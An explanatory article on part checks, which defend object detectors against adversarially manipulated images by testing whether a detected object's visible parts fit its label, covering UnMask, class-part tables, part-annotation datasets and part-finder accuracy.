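# Checking a detected object by its parts: a defence against manipulated images

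## What a part check is and what it is meant to catch

A part check tests the output of an object detector, a program that finds and names the objects in an image. When the detector reports a bicycle, the check looks for wheels, a handlebar, pedals and other parts a bicycle normally has, and accepts the report only if it finds enough of them. The check is a defence against people who tamper with an image to make the detector misname an object. It can catch the error because the wrong name often does not match the parts that are still visible.

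### What a detector outputs

A detector takes an image and returns a list. Each entry consists of a box around some region of the image, a class from a fixed vocabulary ("bicycle", "bird", "bus") and a confidence between 0 and 1. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, write out the steps for YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. The network first proposes a large number of candidate boxes. For each candidate i it computes the position and size of the box, an objectness score Cᵢ (the estimated probability that the box contains any object at all) and a probability pᵢᶜ for every class c. The confidence of the candidate is then

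max over c of Cᵢ · pᵢᶜ

and the program drops every candidate below a threshold, along with boxes that largely overlap a better one. Take a candidate with an objectness of 0.9 and a bicycle probability of 0.8. Its confidence is 0.72, and with a threshold of 0.5 the bicycle enters the list. Each entry that survives is a detection: a report that an object of a named class lies in a given box.

An object detector may well respond to parts such as wheels in its inner layers, but its output doesn't list them. A part check therefore needs a second model, the part finder, to detect the parts visible in the image, and a class-part table that gives the expected parts for each class.

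### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model misreads it while a person does not. Mumuni and Mumuni (2024), in *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, recall an early case: after the addition of faint noise to a photograph of a truck, the classifier AlexNet labelled it an ostrich, with a high probability score, although the picture looked the same as before. (A classifier gives one label to a whole image and draws no boxes.)

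The usual way to make such an image is to run training in reverse. In training, the images stay fixed and the program adjusts the network's weights, a little at a time, so that its error falls. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. Chow and colleagues write one step of this as

x′ₜ₊₁ = Π [ x′ₜ − α · sign(∂L\*/∂x′ₜ) ]

where x′ is the altered image, L\* is the error measured against the output that the attacker wants, α is the step size, and Π is a projection that keeps the altered image within a distance ε of the original. They took ε = 0.031, which is about 8 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ten steps. On PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with 20 object classes, this brought a YOLOv3 detector down from a mean average precision of 83.43% to between 0.31% and 4.58%, depending on the attack. Mean average precision rewards a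 detector both for finding what is there and for not reporting what is not, so these values amount to a collapse. The detectors in that experiment are old by now, and the figures show what the method did to them rather than how a current detector would fare.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the size of the change. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its weights, and can compute the gradient in the formula directly. A black-box attacker can at most send in images and read the answers. Even so, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025), recent black-box methods succeed with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. An attacker can also build a substitute model, craft an image that fools it, and rely on that image to fool the real target too.

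Sources define "grey-box" differently. NIST uses it for everything between white-box and black-box. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) uses it for an attacker who has the training data but does not know the model's architecture. *UnMask* (Freitas, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the main experiment on part checks, uses it for an attacker who has full access to the protected model but does not know about the defence. This last sense is the relevant one here, because the UnMask results come from that setting. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe attackers more clearly by grading knowledge of the model and knowledge of the defence separately, the latter as zero, limited or perfect. On their scale, the UnMask attacker has white-box knowledge of the model and zero knowledge of the check. An attacker who knows about the check and designs the attack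 around it mounts an adaptive attack.

### A bicycle that becomes a bird

The central example appears in UnMask and in its first version, *Extracting Knowledge For Adversarial Detection and Defense in Deep Learning* (Freitas, Chen and Chau, 2019). A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a bicycle. An attacker then changes the pixels slightly so that the classifier outputs "bird", though the photograph looks the same to a person. The class-part table lists a beak, wings and a tail for a bird, but the part finder detects wheels, a saddle and a frame in the altered image. The two sets share no parts, so the check rejects the label. UnMask then replaces it with the class whose parts fit best, here "bicycle".

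The part finder has to work on the altered image, because the original isn't available. The example therefore works only if the alteration, which was computed to fool the classifier, leaves the part finder mostly unaffected. The whole method depends on this condition, and whether it holds has to be tested by experiment.

The example is also simpler than a street scene. UnMask protects a classifier, and the 2019 experiments used only images containing a single class of object. When the check is applied to a detector's output, it must also match each part to the right box. For example, a cyclist's legs fall partly inside the box around the bicycle, so a part finder can correctly detect a leg there even though it belongs to the cyclist.

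### Relabelling, fabrication and hiding

A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier, which can only get its label wrong. Chow and colleagues call a detector's failures mislabelling, fabrication and vanishing. *ODPure* (2026) uses the terms misclassification, generation and disappearance for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a model so that a trigger in the image later causes the error. The plainer names are relabelling, fabrication and hiding.

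Relabelling changes a detected object's class but leaves the object and its box in place. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) defines the attack as swapping the label for one the attacker chooses while keeping the set of correct boxes the same. Chow and colleagues show it on a photograph of a person riding a bicycle. When they aimed for the second most probable class, the detector SSD300 reported a dog on a horse. When they aimed for the least probable one, it reported two buses, each with at least 95% confidence. Chow and colleagues describe the unchanged boxes as camouflage, but these boxes help a part check because they still enclose the real object's parts. The horse should be easy to reject because horses have no wheels, but the bus is harder because buses, like bicycles, have them.

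Fabrication makes the detector report an object where there is none. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) explains why this needs its own method. Earlier targeted attacks raised the score of a wrong class on an object that the detector had already found, so they could not work on an image without objects. A part check should reject a fabricated object because its parts are missing. For example, a stretch of empty road labelled "bicycle" contains no pedals. The check is therefore sensitive to hallucinated parts, which the part finder reports although they are missing or out of sight. False boxes can also contain real parts. The fabrication attack of Chow and colleagues floods the output with false boxes, and a false "bicycle" box that happens to lie across a real bicycle will contain real wheels. Adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that an attacker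 can place in the scene, present another difficulty. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes "appearing attacks", which disguise the patch as an object of the target class. A patch that resembles a bicycle closely enough may well have something like wheels on it.

Hiding removes the detection altogether, so there is no box or label to check. In the same cyclist photograph, SSD300 detected neither the person nor the bicycle after the vanishing attack. The attacker doesn't need to prepare each image separately either. Chow and colleagues also computed a single "universal" perturbation for hiding objects, which could be added to any image in about a thousandth of a second. Computing it took eight hours for one of their detectors. It was weaker than the tailored attacks (YOLOv3 kept a mean average precision of 14.16%, against 0.31% under tailored hiding) but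 still severe.

This limit exists because a check that only accepts or rejects detections cannot add any. It can remove false detections, but it cannot raise recall, the share of the objects present that the detector finds. If an attack relabels a bicycle as a "horse" and the check rejects the "horse" but does nothing more, the bicycle is still unreported. For a car that should brake, the result is the same as after a hiding attack.

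A defender also can't count on an attack having the effect the attacker intended. Chow and colleagues ran images crafted against SSD300 through other detectors. The relabelling attack that had made SSD300 report two buses instead made SSD512 report additional false objects.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that parts identify an object is much older than these attacks. In 1987 the psychologist Irving Biederman proposed recognition-by-components, a theory of human vision. According to this theory, people recognise an object by splitting it into simple volumes called geons, such as cylinders, bricks and wedges, and registering how they fit together. A few dozen kinds of geon would be enough to represent any object, and two or three in the right arrangement are often enough to recognise one, even when the rest of it is hidden.

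The best-known detector on similar lines dates from 2010. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, gave each class a coarse template for the whole object and several finer templates for parts of it. The score of an arrangement is

score = Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ Fᵢ · φ(pᵢ) − Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ dᵢ · (dxᵢ, dyᵢ, dxᵢ², dyᵢ²) + b

Here F₀ is the whole-object template, F₁ to Fₙ are the part templates, φ(pᵢ) is the image features at the position of template i, and b is a constant. The second sum is the penalty for displaced parts, which typically grows as a part moves away from its usual position. The program looks for the placement with the best total. Bicycles needed two such models, one for side views and one for front views, and the parts of the side-view model could shift far enough to match a bicycle doing a wheelie. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs,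 the basic system's average precision was highest for bicycles, at 0.546, and lowest of the 20 classes for birds, at 0.006, well below the other classes.

These parts were not everyday parts such as wheels, which nobody had marked in the training images. The program placed a fixed number of part templates over the regions where the whole-object template carried most weight, then refined them. *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* (2013), by the same researchers, explains that marking parts by hand takes time and is often ambiguous, as when deciding what the right parts of a sofa are. Anyone who writes a class-part table has to make that decision. A deformable part model uses parts to find the object and does not test afterwards whether they fit the label. Its part templates have no names, so they cannot be compared with a list of part names, and because its score is a sum,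 a strong match for the whole object can make up for a missing part.

Neural networks then displaced these models, beginning with R-CNN, the detector introduced in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013). *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (Girshick, Iandola and colleagues, 2014) showed that a deformable part model can be rewritten as a network. With learned features in place of the older hand-made ones, it did significantly better than its predecessors and slightly better than a comparable version of R-CNN. Much of the gain seems to have come from the features, so the change was not a clear defeat for parts. Later detectors nevertheless dropped explicit parts. They learn the whole path from image to box and label together, and no step has to identify a part such as a wheel.

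### Fit and completeness

A part check tests whether an object's parts fit its label. It is easily confused with a completeness check, which is used in industrial inspection to test, for example, whether a bicycle leaving the factory has both pedals. Both checks need a part finder and a list of parts, but they can give opposite answers about the same object.

If a bicycle chained to a railing has had its front wheel stolen, an inspection system should report the missing wheel. A security check should accept the detection, because the object is a bicycle and nobody has manipulated the image. In the altered photograph, the bicycle may be intact, but the label "bird" is still wrong. Inspection has to account for every part and distinguish a missing part from one that is out of view. A security check needs less, since one wheel and a saddle are already evidence against "bird", even if the pedals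 are missing or hidden. A check that required a complete bicycle would raise a false alarm, the rejection of an unmanipulated detection, whenever a bicycle was half hidden behind a parked car.

Experiments on one question can still inform the other. The 2021 DelftBikes study, which uses photographs of bicycles with missing parts, seems to be about completeness. But it also measures how often a part finder reports a part that isn't there, and a security check that relies on a part finder is subject to the same error.

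### Why parts might be harder to fake than a label

A part check gives the attacker more to do. Freitas and colleagues argue that to pass a bicycle off as a bird, the attacker must not only change the label but also make the wheels, saddle and handlebar register as the parts of a bird. Mumuni and Mumuni make a related criticism of conventional defences such as adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. They argue that these defences cannot spot illogical predictions. A part check can catch some of them, such as a bird with wheels.

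Freitas and colleagues support the argument with a distinction between two sorts of feature. Let y be the true label, coded as +1 or −1, and f(x) the value of some feature of image x. The feature is useful if it goes together with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful under the worst change δ, out of a permitted set S, that an attacker can make:

E[ inf over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

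Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting the label correctly, so the network will pick up faint patterns that help with this but that no person would notice and a small change to the image can reverse. Parts with everyday names are supposed to be robust because a few brightness levels of noise do not make a wheel look like a wing.

A wheel may still be recognizable to people, but the check relies on the part finder's output, and the part finder is itself a neural network. In UnMask it is an adapted object detector, from the same broad family as the models that Chow and colleagues successfully attacked. Training it on outlines of wheels teaches it where wheels are but does not prevent it from relying on faint patterns to find them. The argument therefore assumes that the part finder is robust, which would need to be shown.

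It also overstates the attacker's task. If a check accepts a label once enough expected parts appear, the attacker only has to make that many appear. The detector and the part finder work from the same pixels, so someone who knows both can add their errors together and lower the sum with the procedure described earlier. The relabelling attack already steers many outputs at once, changing every label in an image while holding the boxes in place. Each further demand does use up some of the same small allowance of change, so the attack should become harder, but how much harder has to be tested.

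Until someone tests it with an adaptive attack, one designed to get around the check, the claim that many parts are harder to fake than one label remains a reasonable hypothesis. The attackers in the UnMask experiments did not know about the check and accepted any wrong label. An attacker who knew about it could choose a class that shares parts with the true one. NIST observes that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against fairly weak attacks, and that stronger attacks have then broken them.

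## Writing the list of parts each object should have

A part check needs a class-part table, which someone has to write. Freitas and colleagues wrote one for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. It has a column for each class, 37 rows of parts from "arm" to "wing", and a dot wherever a class has the part. The "vehicle" row combines four labels, for the left, right, top and back of a vehicle, and the "coach" row combines another five, for the sides of a railway coach. Counting these labels separately brings the total to 44, the number the part finder learned.

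*logLTN* (Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger, 2023), a paper on training neural networks with logical rules, gives similar lists in words. The lists come from a simplified version of PASCAL-Part, the dataset used to train UnMask's part finder. To make PASCAL-Part, people outlined the parts of objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. A bicycle has a chain wheel (the toothed disc that the pedals turn), a handlebar, a headlight, a saddle and wheels. A motorbike has the same parts without the chain wheel. A bird has a beak, eyes, a head, legs, a neck, a tail, a torso and wings.

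Badreddine and colleagues turn each list into rules of two kinds, which they illustrate with bottles and caps. For bicycles the rules would be

is(x, bicycle) ∧ partOf(y, x) → is(y, chain wheel) ∨ is(y, handlebar) ∨ is(y, headlight) ∨ is(y, saddle) ∨ is(y, wheel)

is(x, chain wheel) ∧ partOf(x, y) → is(y, bicycle)

Under the first rule, any part of a bicycle must be one of the five on the list. Under the second, a chain wheel can belong only to a bicycle. Neither rule requires a bicycle to have any parts, so an empty stretch of road labelled "bicycle" would satisfy both. A real bicycle with a rear-view mirror would break the first rule. The rules suited the paper's purpose, which was to help a network learn when only 5% of its training data had labels, but a defence also has to react when expected parts are missing.

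### Required, usual, optional and excluding parts

A table that marks each part with a dot doesn't distinguish a bicycle's wheels from its headlight, although almost all bicycles have wheels and many have no headlight. It therefore makes sense to grade the parts. A part is required for a class if its absence from a clear view is reason enough to doubt the label. It is usual if most members of the class have it, so that its absence is weak evidence against the label. It is optional if it fits the class but its absence is not evidence against the label, and excluding if its presence is evidence against the label.

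This grading is a proposal; the UnMask experiments used plain dots. The entries below are a first draft that somebody would still have to compare with photographs.

| Class | Required | Usual | Optional | Excluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | wheel | frame, handlebar, saddle, pedal, chain wheel | headlight, basket, mirror | exhaust pipe, beak, wing |
| Motorbike | wheel | handlebar, saddle, headlight, engine, exhaust pipe | mirror, windscreen, licence plate | beak, wing |
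| Unicycle | wheel | saddle, pedal | mudguard | second wheel, beak, wing |
| Balance bike | wheel | frame, handlebar, saddle | footrest, basket | pedal, chain wheel, exhaust pipe |
| Bird | head or torso | beak, wing, tail, leg, eye | crest | wheel, handlebar, saddle |

Pedals do not rule out a motorbike, because mopeds can have them. The unicycle's entry works only if the check counts wheels, because every unicycle part in the first two columns is also a bicycle part. Even with counting, a bicycle whose front half is hidden behind a parked car shows the same parts as a unicycle: one wheel, a saddle and a pedal.

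Excluding parts are the easiest to misread, even though they look like the strongest evidence. For example, the box around a real sparrow perched on a handlebar also contains part of a bicycle. An excluding part should therefore count only when it belongs to the detected object, and the box alone is often not enough to tell. It is safer to treat such a part as strong evidence against the label than to reject the label outright.

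The grades need not depend on one person's judgement, because labelled photographs allow counting. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, present ROCK, a recogniser that scores an object by its pairs of adjoining parts, such as a bird's head and torso. Each pair r gets the weight

wᵣ = Nᵣ / Σ Nᵣ

where Nᵣ is the number of times the pair occurs in the training images and the sum runs over all pairs listed for the class. Their reason is that people easily overlook a wing, and that something often blocks the view of a cat's legs. A pair that rarely appears then contributes little to the score.

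The same counting works for single parts. If annotators outlined a saddle in 850 of 1,000 bicycle photographs (an invented figure), the saddle is a usual part and not a required one. The count depends on both how many bicycles have a saddle and how often the saddle is in view. This combined count is right for a part check, because the part finder has only the photograph to work from. Because visibility affects the count, counts from one camera may not suit another. For example, a shop catalogue shows bicycles side-on with every part visible, unlike most views of bicycles in traffic.

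### Why "has pedals" is a poor requirement

Pedals work poorly as a required part of a bicycle, though they seem to define one and UnMask's own description includes them. A balance bike, which a small child pushes along with their feet, has none. A handcycle has hand cranks instead. Owners take pedals off to pack a bicycle for a flight. When someone is riding, their shoes cover much of the pedals, and from the front the pedals are only a few pixels wide.

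Whether the balance bike is an exception or a class of its own depends on the detector. If the detector has a separate class for balance bikes, they can have their own column in the table, with pedals as an excluding part. Most detectors have coarser classes. If the detector was trained to label balance bikes as bicycles, the bicycle column has to accept them even though they have no pedals, because the table has to describe whatever is labelled "bicycle" in the training images.

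A more basic obstacle is that neither UnMask's table nor the list printed by Badreddine and colleagues includes pedals or the frame. A part finder trained on those labels cannot detect either part, so a rule that required one of them would reject every bicycle. Anyone who adds a part to the table must also supply labelled examples of it.

General-purpose models do not yet seem to remove that need. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its hand-drawn outlines with the output of VLPart, a model that takes part names as text, and SAM, a general segmentation model. VLPart gave roughly sensible names only for kinds of parts in its training data, and SAM's outlines had no names. This evidence is limited because the comparison was visual, covered only a handful of pictures, and was meant to show the value of a new dataset.

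### Part overlap

The more parts two classes have in common, the less a part check can do to tell them apart. Part overlap measures this for a set of classes:

part overlap = parts that belong to more than one class / all distinct parts in the set

Freitas and colleagues built four sets of classes to study the effect of overlap in parts. They report the number of distinct parts and the percentage overlap, which together give the number of shared parts.

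| Class set | Classes | Distinct parts | Shared parts | Part overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS3a | 3 | 29 | 2 | 6.89% |
| CS3b | 3 | 18 | 9 | 50.00% |
| CS5a | 5 | 34 | 8 | 23.53% |
| CS5b | 5 | 34 | 10 | 29.41% |

Overlap affected detection more than the number of classes did. Freitas and colleagues conclude that users can choose classes with little overlap. They argue that confusing a dog with a cat often matters less than confusing a car with a person. This is fair for some uses, but a street camera will see motorbikes whether or not they overlap with another class.

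A single overlap percentage for a whole set can also hide pairs of objects that share most of their parts. In the lists of Badreddine and colleagues, bicycle, motorbike and bird have 13 distinct parts between them, of which the bicycle and the motorbike share four: handlebar, headlight, saddle and wheel. The overlap of the set is 4/13, or 31%, close to that of CS5b. The bicycle and the bird have no parts in common, but the bicycle and the motorbike share four of their five distinct parts, an overlap of 80%.

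How well the check catches a false label also depends on the direction of the error. Every part on the motorbike list is also on the bicycle list, so a bicycle that an attacker has relabelled "motorbike" can show all the expected parts. A motorbike relabelled "bicycle" lacks only the chain wheel, a small part that a trouser leg can cover on a real bicycle.

A little probability shows why the same wheel is worth so much in one comparison and nothing in another. Suppose that the part finder reports a wheel in 95% of bicycle photographs, 95% of motorbike photographs and 2% of bird photographs. (These figures are only for illustration.) The detector's label is "bird", and the alternative is that the object is really a bicycle. When the part finder reports a wheel, the odds between the two change by the factor

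P(wheel | bird) / P(wheel | bicycle) = 0.02 / 0.95 ≈ 1/48

If the bicycle and the bird were equally likely beforehand, finding a wheel makes the bicycle 48 times as likely as the bird. If the label is "motorbike" instead, the factor is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so finding a wheel doesn't help distinguish it from a bicycle. A chain wheel would help. If the part finder reports one in 60% of bicycle photographs and, by mistake, in 5% of motorbike photographs, finding it favours the bicycle by 12 to 1. Failing to find it favours the motorbike by only 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4 to 1.

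The remedy for a close pair is therefore to add parts that only one of the two objects has. With pedals on the bicycle list and an engine and exhaust pipe on the motorbike list, the two would share four of eight parts instead of four of five. Adding more shared parts, such as tyres or brake levers, would make more work for the annotators without helping the check distinguish the two objects.

In the lists of Badreddine and colleagues, bus and car have identical entries, as do cow and sheep, so their parts cannot distinguish them. Boat, chair, sofa and dining table have empty entries, so if an attacker relabels a bicycle "boat", the check has no expected parts to look for. Excluding parts, which an object should not have, partly solve this problem, because it is easier to agree that a boat has no handlebar than to agree on the parts of a sofa.

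Part lists can also overlap because parts that look different share a name, as a human leg and a dog's leg do. In the cyclist photograph from Chow and colleagues' experiments, the attack made the detector label the person as a dog and the bicycle as a horse. The lists for a bicycle and a horse have no parts in common, but seven of the nine parts listed for a dog are also listed for a person: ear, eye, head, leg, neck, nose and torso.

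In ROCK, Li and colleagues avoid overlap between classes by giving each class its own set of parts, so that a dog's head and a person's head have different labels. But the part finder must then identify what kind of animal a head belongs to, which is close to the task the attacked model has just failed. Badreddine and colleagues take a middle course with wings, splitting them into animal and artificial wings, whereas UnMask's table has a single row for "wing".

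### Where part labels come from

Drawing outlines around parts is slow, so most part checks will start from an existing dataset. Li and colleagues compare the main ones in their PartImageNet++ paper. In their counts, a part category is usually specific to one kind of object, so a cat's head and a bird's head are two categories.

| Dataset | Object classes | Part categories | Images | Part outlines |
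|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | 20 | 193 | 19,000 | 363,500 |
| PartImageNet | 158 | 609 | 24,000 | 112,000 |
| PACO | 75 | 456 | 76,700 | 641,400 |
| PartImageNet++ | 1,000 | 3,308 | 100,000 | 406,400 |

The bicycle parts listed above come from PASCAL-Part. Its reported size depends on how finely the parts are divided. The original labels include 18 kinds of leg, such as "right front lower leg" and "left back upper leg", and Freitas and colleagues merged them all into "leg" so that their part finder would generalise better. They trained and tested the part finder on 180,423 outlines in 9,323 images, about half the totals in the comparison. *Matcher* (2023), which describes a method for outlining parts from a single example, uses a version with 56 parts. Badreddine and colleagues' lists contain 39 different part names.

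Merging part labels loses little information useful for a security check, since a left leg and a right leg are equally good evidence of a horse. But it changes the overlap between part lists. If two animals share eight leg labels, they have eight shared parts before the merger and one afterwards. Overlap percentages from two papers are comparable only if both papers divide the parts in the same way.

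PartImageNet covers 158 classes, mostly animals, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its labels for man-made things are less thorough. Cars, for example, are labelled with only a body, a side mirror and tyres. Because of such labels, the ROCK team removed cars from the PartImageNet images it used, and the PartImageNet++ team had cars annotated again, with windows, wheels and separate sides. The PartImageNet++ team kept the old annotations for 90 classes that passed its inspection. Judging by their ImageNet codes, these classes include the tandem, the mountain bike and the tricycle.

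*PACO* (2023) concentrates on common objects and has the most outlines. Its 456 combinations of object and part use only 200 part names, so each name applies to more than two kinds of object on average. PACO is weaker on small parts. For its own tests, *Matcher* removed the PACO categories that had only one example and then the outlines of extremely small area, because these made the evaluation unreliable. This left 303 parts, a third fewer. Such a filter is likely to remove parts like pedals.

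PartImageNet++ is the most useful of the four as a model for writing a table, because it had to define parts for 910 classes from scratch. It started with Wikidata, a public database of facts, which divides a hammer into handle, striker and hammerhead. Where Wikidata had no clear answer, PartImageNet++ asked volunteers which parts mattered for recognising the object. It aimed for three to eight parts per class, which together had to make up the whole object. When two parts largely overlapped, as a guitar's strings and fingerboard do, it kept the larger. It treated a flatworm, which has no obvious parts, as a single part.

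Not all of these rules suit a part check. Parts that cover the whole object help in training a network to draw outlines, but a check can ignore half the object if the other half is distinctive. In the PASCAL-Part lists, the chain wheel is the only part that separates a bicycle from a motorbike, even though it covers very little of the bicycle. The rule about overlapping parts is worth keeping, because a wheel and its spokes are not independent pieces of evidence. PartImageNet++ records 317 cases in which one part lies inside another, such as a horn within a head, and a check could use these records to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

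The dataset also gives a reason to keep the required column short. Annotators marked only one or two parts in 46% of its images, and three or four in another 45%, so a table that required four parts of every object would reject many genuine ones. These percentages may count kinds of part rather than single outlines, because the total of 406,364 outlines averages about four per image, which is more than the percentages seem to allow.

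### The handlebars in UnMask

Converting labels from one dataset to another can introduce errors that nobody notices in the finished table. Freitas and colleagues disclose one in the 2020 version of UnMask. When they converted PASCAL-Part to a more common file format, they mislabelled the handlebars of bicycles and motorbikes as "hand". They call the error minor and say it had little effect because the experiments used neither class.

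UnMask's running example is a bicycle that an attacker passes off as a bird, but none of the four class sets contains bicycles. No published UnMask result measures this illustration. The trained part finder could not have produced the parts in the illustration either, since "frame" and "pedal" are not among its 44 labels. The ten PASCAL-Part classes in the ROCK experiments also exclude bicycles.

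The wrong label may have affected other classes. The part finder learned all 44 labels together, so unless somebody removed the handlebars from its training images, it learned to report them as hands. In a system that did include bicycles, "hand" would become a part that bicycles share with people, and a bicycle relabelled "person" would appear to have one of the parts expected of a person.

Such errors take little work to find, because a mistake that affects every handlebar in a dataset would show up in the first few bicycles checked. For PartImageNet++, inspectors looked at ten randomly chosen images from each class with the outlines drawn in, and sent the whole class back if two of them broke the rules.

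## Finding the parts in the image

The part finder can be a segmenter trained on outlined parts, a segmenter that takes part names as text, or a vision-language model that answers questions about an image. These models differ in how much labelling they need and in the errors they make. The errors matter more for a security check, because hallucinated parts can make the check accept a false label.

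### A segmenter trained on part outlines

A segmenter marks the pixels that belong to each thing it finds. UnMask uses a segmenter called Mask R-CNN. A backbone network turns the photograph into a grid of features, and a smaller network proposes regions that may contain something. Mask R-CNN then computes a class, a corrected box and a mask (a yes or no for every pixel) for each region. The classes are normally whole objects, but Freitas and colleagues used their 44 part labels instead, so a training example was a photograph of a bicycle together with the outline of one wheel.

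UnMask keeps only the names of the parts it finds and discards the masks. Two wheels therefore become a single entry, "wheel", so a check built this way couldn't apply a rule that depends on counting, such as telling a unicycle from a bicycle by the number of wheels.

Freitas and colleagues trained the part finder for 40 passes over 7,457 photographs and tested it on 936 others. Its mean average precision was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they say is in line with Mask R-CNN's results on other datasets. This figure averages over all 44 parts, so it doesn't show how well the model finds any one of them. The model handled up to four images a second on a single Nvidia Titan X, a graphics card from the mid-2010s. This is the slowest step in UnMask, so it limits the speed of the whole check. Checking video at 25 frames a second would need seven such cards, a newer card, or a rule for checking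 only some frames.

### A segmenter prompted with part names

An open-vocabulary segmenter takes part names as text, so someone can ask it for pedals or a frame, which UnMask's labels lack. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-Seg*, describe a recent one. It builds on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, which turns both pictures and words into vectors of the same kind. For each position i in the image and each name j, the program computes the cosine similarity

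S(i, j) = Fᵛ(i) · Fᵗ(j) / (‖Fᵛ(i)‖ ‖Fᵗ(j)‖)

where Fᵛ(i) is the image vector at that position and Fᵗ(j) is the vector for the name. The result is one map per name, with high values where the image resembles the word. The maps are rough, so further layers refine them in two ways. One compares neighbouring positions, which usually belong to the same part, and the other compares the competing names. Earlier systems did this in sequence, and an error in one step carried over into the next. PCA-Seg runs the two side by side and merges the results, and a decoder then draws the masks.

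The usual score for such a system is the intersection over union, or IoU: the area that the predicted and the true region share, divided by the area that they cover together. Two boxes of equal size that half cover each other have an IoU of one third. *Fine-Grained Image-Text Correspondence with Cost Aggregation for Open-Vocabulary Part Segmentation* (2025), which introduced the previous best system, describes two of the test sets. Pascal-Part-116 has 116 part classes from 17 kinds of object, and ADE20K-Part-234 has 234 from 44 kinds. Each set has two versions of the test. In one the segmenter gets only the image, and in the other it also gets the true outline and label of every object. PCA-Seg's mean IoU, in per cent, was:

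| Test set | Input | Part classes seen in training | Unseen part classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-Part-116 | image only | 57.2 | 43.5 |
| Pascal-Part-116 | image, object outlines and labels | 60.5 | 47.1 |
| ADE20K-Part-234 | image only | 40.8 | 19.2 |
| ADE20K-Part-234 | image, object outlines and labels | 56.3 | 48.2 |

Progress has been fast. In the same comparison, the 2023 system VLPart scored 9.0% on the unseen classes of Pascal-Part-116 with the image alone, and the 2025 system scored 40.5%.

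The image-only rows are the relevant ones for a part check, because the other rows assume that the object label is correct, which is what the check has to test. If a segmenter were given the false label "bird" for a bicycle, it would search the image for bird parts such as a beak. For the same reason, it seems safer to prompt the segmenter with the part names of every class. If it were given only "beak", "wing" and "tail", it would have no correct name for a wheel.

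Mean IoU is also a poor fit for this purpose because it measures how accurately each part is outlined. A mask that covers only half of a wheel scores poorly, but it is still good evidence of a wheel. A good average can also hide parts that the segmenter misses entirely. In one picture that Yin and colleagues show, the 2025 system labels a dog's torso as its neck and misses the nose.

The whole PCA-Seg network takes 0.89 seconds per image, which is slower than UnMask's part finder, even though Yin and colleagues used much newer graphics cards.

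### A vision-language model asked about each part

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and outputs a text answer. To find parts with one, a program crops the image to the detected object, queries the model about each part in turn, and restricts the answers to a few fixed options that the program can read. This method needs no outlines or training, and it works for any part that has a name.

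In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) used nearly this procedure, but on whole photographs. They asked ten models to write out their reasoning and then say whether a named part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On 118 photographs that contained the part, the models chose one of the two "visible" answers in 93.2% to 98.3% of cases.

Without a test on objects that lack the part, this high score is only weak evidence that the part finder works well, because a program that answered "visible" to every question would have scored 100%.

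### DelftBikes: what detectors report when a part is missing

The most detailed test of this kind on bicycles is DelftBikes, a dataset that Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021), in *Hallucination in Object Detection*, built for industrial inspection. It has 10,000 photographs of one bicycle each. Annotators drew a box for each of 22 parts in every photograph and gave the part one of four states:

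| State | Meaning | Share of all parts |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | clearly there, with no sign of damage | 60.5% |
| Absent | entirely gone, with nothing in front of its place | 19.5% |
| Occluded | partly or completely hidden, such as a saddle under a plastic bag | 14% |
| Damaged | broken or incomplete | 6% |

The average photograph therefore has about four absent parts and three occluded ones. Many of the absent parts are accessories, and the dress guard, which keeps a skirt out of the back wheel, is absent most often. Annotators drew a box even for an absent part, where it would most likely have been.

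Kayhan and colleagues compared three detectors, using 8,000 photographs for training and 2,000 for testing. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet both used a ResNet-50 backbone and were trained first on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then for ten passes over DelftBikes. YOLOv3 was trained from scratch for 200 passes. For the evaluation, intact and damaged parts counted as "present", and absent and occluded parts counted as "missing". The detectors received boxes only for present parts during training, so the place where a saddle was missing was unmarked background.

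All three found wheels well and small parts badly, as measured by average precision, the usual metric. Bells and dynamos scored below 12%, and half the parts scored below 20%. This version of the metric is demanding because it also rewards tightly fitting boxes, but the results suggest that some parts may score far below an average such as UnMask's 0.56.

The main result is recall, which Kayhan and colleagues computed separately for present and missing parts. A good part finder has high recall for present parts and low "recall" for missing ones. When location counted, a predicted box had to overlap a present part with an IoU of at least 0.5, or a missing part's likely location with an IoU of at least 0.1. When location did not count, a report of the part anywhere in the image was enough.

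| Model | Location counts? | Present parts found | Missing parts reported | F_vv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | yes | 83% | 28% | 0.72 |
| RetinaNet | yes | 90% | 62% | 0.38 |
| YOLOv3 | yes | 83% | 64% | 0.36 |
| Faster R-CNN | no | 92% | 32% | 0.68 |
| RetinaNet | no | 99% | 79% | 0.21 |
| YOLOv3 | no | 95% | 77% | 0.23 |
| Whole-image classifier | no | 91% | 32% | 0.68 |

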